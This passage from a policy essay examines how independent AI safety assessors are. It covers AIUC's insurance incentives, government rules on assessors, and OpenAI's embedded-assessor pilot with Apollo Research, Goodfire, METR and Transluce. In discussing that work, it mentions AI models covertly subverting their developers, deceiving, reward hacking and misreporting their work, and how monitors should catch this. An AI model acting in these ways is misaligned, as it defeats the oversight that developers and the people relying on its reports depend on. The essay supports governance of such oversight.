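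The partnership adds an outside check that AIUC-1 lacked. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review every three years, and the AICPA has told its reviewers to compare reports for suspicious similarities. But those reviewers are accountants, who can judge whether a firm properly examined a client's access controls but would find it much harder to judge whether AIUC's scenarios were any good. Unless the AICPA recruits people who can rerun some of the tests, the testing, which is the new half of the package, will get the least scrutiny. Buyers may not notice, because the accounting firm's name will be on the whole package.

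### Does an insurer want an honest certificate?

Critics compare AIUC to credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to rate their own bonds. AIUC's founders reply that the company would suffer directly from losses on the agents it certifies, so it has good reason to be strict. UL's early history supports this reasoning, because the fire insurers who funded the laboratory bore the losses when it made mistakes. Whether AIUC has the same incentive depends on who pays the claims on the agents it certifies.

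AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover, backed by other insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies for a partner, reportedly Beazley, and earns commission on the premiums. It may also earn a bonus, called a contingent commission, if claims stay low across all the policies it has arranged.

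Suppose, with invented figures, that certifying an unsafe agent adds a 10% chance of a $5 million claim. The insurer that pays claims then expects to lose an extra $500,000. If that equals the whole premium, the insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment. The certifier earns $100,000 for the certificate and $75,000 in commission for arranging the policy. If a claim would cost it only a $25,000 bonus on that policy, its expected loss is $2,500, and it does far better by approving the agent. But if one large claim would cancel the bonus on all 100 policies it has arranged, its expected loss is $250,000, and it does better by refusing.

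So whether the founders' argument is right could depend on a clause in a private contract. AIUC could largely settle the matter by disclosing how much it earns from certificates, from ordinary commission and from low claims. It also has a longer-term reason to be careful, since a run of bad claims might drive away its insurance partner, and the certificate would then lose most of its value. That partner is the nearest equivalent of UL's fire insurers. If it kept writing policies after several years of claims, that would be better evidence for AIUC-1 than any statement from AIUC.

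Even an insurer that pays every claim itself would be an imperfect check on dishonesty, because it loses money only when somebody discovers a harm, proves it and claims for it under the policy. An agent that crashes a customer's database will quickly lead to a claim, but one that exaggerates how well it has done its work may never lead to one. The insurer could therefore rationally demand strict tests for crashes and hardly any for exaggeration.

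If a policy is capped at $50 million, the insurer pays no more for a $5 billion disaster than for a $50 million one, so it has less reason to guard against the larger one. An insurer also doesn't need agents to be safe, as long as it charges enough for the risk. It might certify a dubious agent and charge a high premium, and the hospital would see the certificate but not the premium.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance in place of private verifiers that developers choose and pay. Insurers could then lose their own money if they misjudged the risks. The argument is strongest for frequent, visible and moderately expensive harms, which insurers have long known how to price. Deception by a leading model is harder to price because there are few past claims to learn from, and one flaw could affect thousands of policyholders on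 the same day. Insurers might exclude it from coverage, as they do with other risks they can't price.

### What governments ask of assessors

As a first step towards a profession of individual assurers, the UK government asked a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need. The government gave sensible reasons for not starting with certification of assurers' methods. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average, in which time a leading AI developer may replace its model several times. A code of ethics can be ready sooner, but it does little to make a firm independent if its staff, however well trained, depend on one client for their salaries.

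The EU is working on requirements for firms, including a proposal to score outside evaluators, which its AI Office discussed with experts in July. According to the European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026), that workshop mainly concerned evaluators that developers engage, and didn't cover the experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model under the AI Act. Those appointees don't depend on developers for business, so the rules on independence matter most for the evaluators that developers pick. The Office chose participants for their experience in evaluating models or their published work on governance, which makes sense, but some of them may have to meet the entry requirements they are advising on.

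#### The White House accord

American policy has moved fastest and requires the least of assessors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the companies' safety controls work. On December 3 they set a deadline of December 31 for each company to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline.

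The accord also sets no qualifications for assessors, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the criticism is correct. Under the accord, the imagined vendor with $4 million of monitor sales to a developer could also audit that developer, and so could a firm with no experience of AI.

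The deadline makes this worse. Companies had four weeks to find an auditor in a field where qualified people are scarce, and the quickest choice is a firm that already works for them. The companies and the government haven't settled which "key areas" the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). An auditor hired in December may therefore have to accept whatever scope its client proposes.

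#### Bills in Congress

Three bills would put firmer arrangements in place, but none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. This would avoid commercial conflicts of interest, but it would depend on the government's ability to hire good evaluators and let them work without interference.

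The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July would have required the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers objects that under this and similar schemes, including the one Fathom supports, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. The bills' sponsors could fix much of this by letting the regulator assign verifiers and re-test a sample of their verdicts.

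States have started legislating on their own. Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. Legal protection makes a certificate worth far more to a developer than a marketing badge, so a developer would pay more for a lenient one. It also weakens the hospital's claim against the developer, making the assurer the obvious party to sue, if the assurer's disclaimer allows it. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would give developers their own reason to want an assurer that finds problems before their customers do.

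## How today's vendors are set up

Without waiting for Congress, OpenAI named four outside organisations as its first embedded assessors on November 16, 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The four organisations differ in most of the factors that affect an assurer's independence.

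| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Private company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Owners | Shareholders, including venture investors | Shareholders, including Anthropic | None | None |
| Main product | Watcher, a monitor for coding agents | Silico, an interpretability platform | No commercial product | Docent, a transcript tool |
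| Developers' money | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, apart from free use of models | Allowed with disclosure, but no fee for this pilot |
| Subject at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | What happens inside models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults |
| People and scope | Six Apollo staff, with access that OpenAI limits | Goodfire's researchers, using Goodfire's platform | METR sets priorities within the chosen run | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
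| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Findings as the work progresses | In an earlier joint report, developers approved the non-public details | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, its foundation's safety committee and the public |

OpenAI can ask Transluce, which takes no fee, and Apollo for much the same redactions. The commercial differences between them matter less for redactions than for what an assessor might want from OpenAI later.

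### Apollo Research

Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds money and handles paperwork for a newer project. In December 2024, Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Meanwhile, it was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft.

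In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Apollo's stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks from the most advanced AI systems. It argued that safety research and tools were far behind what was needed, that demand for its work was growing quickly, and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand.

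Apollo's fundraising trouble gives it a good case that a company can grow more easily than a nonprofit. The case that only a company can do this work is much weaker, because METR and Transluce are nonprofits in the same pilot and Britain's much larger AI Security Institute runs on public money. Apollo's own announcement claims only that scale is "easier to achieve as a PBC".

Growth will probably have to come from products. Four leading developers would need about 19 assessments a year. At an invented price of $1 million each, those would bring in about $19 million, shared among several assessors. That could support a healthy small firm, but venture investors usually hope for much more. If Apollo's investors do well, it will most likely be because many companies bought its software, and assurance could end up as a small part of the business.

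#### Watcher and its customers

Watcher is the first such product. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) compares it to the software that companies use to manage employees' devices and detect attacks on them. A customer's security team sets firm limits on what coding agents may do, and the customer's engineers configure the rest. One version blocks dangerous actions live, and another lets the customer review what its agents have done.

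Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and later to a broader market. That first group could include both banks and OpenAI. Selling to banks would give Apollo more to lose from a false report, but selling to OpenAI would give it a reason to be lenient. Apollo could address much of the concern about leniency by publishing what share of its revenue comes from each developer it assesses.

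#### What protects the mission

Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the sixth seat will exist only if the board expands. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. He seems unlikely to let Apollo be too lenient with OpenAI, though OpenAI might wonder whether he would be as quick to question an overly harsh report.

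Mission directors would hold one of three seats now and two of six later, so the other directors could outvote them either way on an ordinary majority vote. Permission to put the mission first is also much weaker than a veto over decisions such as selling the company to a developer. Apollo says it is still working on further governance mechanisms, and a veto over such a sale would be a good one to add.

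A vendor's status as a public benefit corporation gives little protection to those who rely on its reports. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue the directors of such a corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so a hospital misled by a report could not sue on those grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are also public benefit corporations, but few people would accept either company's assessment of itself on that basis.

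Apollo seems to have handled the change openly. It had discussed the possibility in public since 2023, and it paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. TRUSTe, by contrast, let clients keep calling it a nonprofit after it had become a company. Apollo's investors include the venture firms Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and 50Y, which led the round. Relying parties would also want to know whether any of its investors own shares in AI developers, since those investors would then have money at stake in both Apollo and the developers it reports on.

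#### Conflicts at OpenAI

In the pilot, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours they have flagged.

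Apollo therefore sees how monitoring works inside a company that could become a customer for Watcher or a competitor to it. If Apollo reports serious gaps, readers might wonder whether it exaggerated them to encourage OpenAI to buy a monitor, and if it reports none, whether it was protecting a future sale. Apollo could reduce both suspicions by promising not to sell Watcher to OpenAI for a fixed period after the reports.

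Self-review is a more immediate problem. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a September 2026 pilot on OpenAI's system for reviewing what its coding agents do, and Apollo has since been helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. Apollo also worked with OpenAI to evaluate training meant to prevent scheming. If either project affected the models and monitors that Apollo now assesses, Apollo will partly be judging the results of its own advice.

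Apollo's internal separation is also looser than it first appears. It announced a separate product team in January, but by May it had a monitoring team whose research and product groups "feed into each other". This is a sensible way to build a monitor, and Apollo also has a separate team studying scheming. But readers should know which of the six people at OpenAI also work on Watcher, or will return to it when the pilot ends.

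Apollo has to divide its attention between assurance, research and its product. In May, it ranked evaluations of current models second to research on whether future models will scheme. By the end of September, it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, and in October it said its work on developers' monitors would now focus mainly on embedded evaluations. Changing plans that quickly is normal for a young company, but a relying party needs an assurer that will still be interested in the same question when the next model comes out.

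### Goodfire

Goodfire's work at OpenAI has different aims. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of its main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment."

Goodfire's work with OpenAI looks like contract research, whether or not OpenAI pays for it. An assurance engagement begins with a claim that an outsider wants checked and ends with a verdict on it. Apollo has four such claims. Goodfire has a list of useful tasks, and its main audience already works at OpenAI. It will publish findings along the way, but a finding about how a model represents deception is different from a verdict that the model is honest.

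OpenAI may still learn more from Goodfire than from a formal assessor, because Goodfire's researchers are free to investigate puzzling results and help fix the cause. But OpenAI calls all four organisations embedded assessors, so a hospital that reads the announcement could reasonably expect four independent verdicts when it will get at most three.

Goodfire could become an assurer for part of the work. It would have to name a claim before starting, say what evidence would count against that claim, and commit to publishing the answer. Even then, the published work would advertise its own product, Silico, to other AI developers, so Goodfire would have a commercial interest in impressive results. Another team should therefore repeat any important result with different tools.

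#### Anthropic's stake and OpenAI's interest

Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, which was led by Menlo Ventures, also an investor in Anthropic. The stake is probably too small to matter much to Anthropic's finances. It matters more that Goodfire, which is partly owned by OpenAI's closest rival, will see how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI evidently accepted this, presumably under a confidentiality agreement.

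OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

The $5 billion figure overstates the temptation to please OpenAI, because Goodfire's owners would be giving up a valuable company. If they thought it was worth $4.5 billion on its own, the offer would leave them $500 million better off. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, so its owners may have seen no gain in selling. Their view could change if sales disappoint or a funding round goes badly.

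OpenAI could also get some of what it wanted by hiring a few of the company's researchers instead of buying the company. In a field this small, an assessor's staff may be thinking about their next job even when its owners don't plan to sell. The pilot's cooling-off periods could help with job offers.

### METR and Transluce

METR and Transluce have no shareholders hoping for a sale, but both have accepted significant limits.

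METR's main assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.) METR may examine versions of the model saved during training, records of its attempts, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its methods as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of those monitors.

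This arrangement is good for finding problems in one important run. OpenAI agreed to open its largest run, so it has not steered METR toward something trivial. But METR can't conclude from this evidence that OpenAI's other runs were free of problems, and a headline such as "METR examines OpenAI's training" would overstate what METR can know.

METR had a wider scope in an earlier project that covered several developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave it access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Before METR wrote the public report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, which made the result harder for readers to check. The project assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed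 it to be repeated at regular intervals, regardless of model releases, so that a developer would find it harder to choose a flattering moment for the assessment.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models. It will have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. It will see selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. This could be one of the most useful parts of the pilot for relying parties, because developers produce most of the honesty scores for new models themselves.

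Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce can't publish results on that model. If the public model misreported its work in 2% of tasks and the internal one in 10%, Transluce could publish only the first figure. It can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so an alert reader might suspect that something was missing.

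The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see both figures. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This is a real safeguard because the committee has more authority than the staff who negotiate with assessors. But the committee is part of the Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it, so outsiders have to trust the committee much as they trust OpenAI.

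Transluce may also use some of its own tools during the pilot. If OpenAI's staff see Docent and like it, they might become paying users. This is a small version of Goodfire's conflict. Transluce's policy is to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers, so readers should eventually be able to see whether the conflict has grown.

### The dispute over access

The four organisations' announcements disappointed many safety researchers, who remembered Altman's September 12 promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the messages OpenAI's employees send on Slack, which would be valuable to an assessor because people often discuss problems there long before anyone documents them officially.

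Some of the strongest criticism has come from the assessors themselves. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, because the dangerous behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final version of the model. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release.

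Apollo accepted the pilot, although it said the terms fell short of a credible embedded evaluation. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result.

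These complaints are modest evidence that Apollo is independent of OpenAI. A supplier that mainly wanted to keep OpenAI happy would probably have kept quiet, at least until the work was finished. But Apollo risks less by complaining about access than by publishing a finding that hurts OpenAI's sales, and complaining in advance also prepares readers for an inconclusive report.

#### What employees can tell assessors

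An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, OpenAI might refuse to confirm it, and Apollo might find no logs that prove it. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had declined an attestation, but not learn about the monitor. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it could also keep out the information that interviews are best at uncovering, because an assessor could find problems in the official records without interviewing anyone.

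Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. On October 9, five weeks before the pilot was announced, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

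Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules and still have frightened other employees into silence. An engineer deciding whether to mention a worrying result to an assessor doesn't know the details either, and may reasonably keep quiet.

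Critics see the pilot's list of pre-approved employees as a way for OpenAI to control who speaks, but the list could also reassure nervous employees on it that they are allowed to talk. OpenAI could keep that benefit and reduce its control by letting assessors choose some of the names and by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions in good faith.

#### OpenAI's reasons

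OpenAI replied, according to NPR, that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for starting small. Its unreleased models and training methods would be very valuable to competitors, and one of the four assessors is partly owned by a competitor. It also makes sense to test secure workspaces and dispute procedures on a limited scale. But this defence is less convincing because Altman had promised something much broader two months earlier. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot and say clearly that it doesn't fulfil that promise.

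Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that the company gets time to fix problems before the findings are published. Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. The case for them is weaker with honesty findings, because users who learn that a model misreports its work can start checking it immediately. A delay can also make a finding obsolete. If OpenAI had 90 days to respond and replaced the model after 11 weeks, the report would come out about two weeks after the replacement, too late to help anyone decide whether to use the old model.

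### The pilot on the AI Assurance Levels

One way to judge how much the pilot could establish is the scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues designed it to tell readers how confident they can be in an audit's conclusions:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
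- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

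They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which would include OpenAI.

By these descriptions, the pilot looks like AAL-1 with some of the access that AAL-2 requires.

| Assessor | Closer to AAL-2 | Closer to AAL-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training data, saved versions of models and monitoring records | Narrow scope, and OpenAI must attest to some facts |
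| METR | Freedom to choose what to investigate within the run | Covers a single run |
| Transluce | Raw reasoning, an unreleased model and safety documents | Sees selected evaluations and can publish only on released models |
| Goodfire | Access to models' inner workings | No claim on which to give outsiders a verdict |

The main thing missing is breadth. None of the four has the job of assessing OpenAI as a whole, including how its managers respond when a safety team objects to a launch. METR's earlier project was closer to AAL-2 in breadth because it looked at how companies used and monitored their models internally.

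The four assessments together might come closer to AAL-2 than any one does alone. Apollo could find that training rewarded deception, METR could find signs of it in the largest run, and Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests would have missed it. Someone would have to combine those findings, though, and each assessor works under its own agreement. OpenAI is best placed to do this, but because it is the company being assessed, a lead assessor with the right to read all four sets of findings in full would be a better choice.

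A higher level would not make a conflicted assurer independent either. Goodfire could receive every file OpenAI has and still hope to sell software to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's four assessors have visibly different terms. That is understandable in a pilot, but a developer that can offer each assessor a different deal can learn which ones will accept the least favourable terms.

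Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They propose occasional deep assessments, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly. Continuous monitoring requires software that somebody has to build, maintain and pay for. Apollo and Transluce already make tools that could do part of that job, so better assurance may increase developers' dependence on the same firms that assess them.
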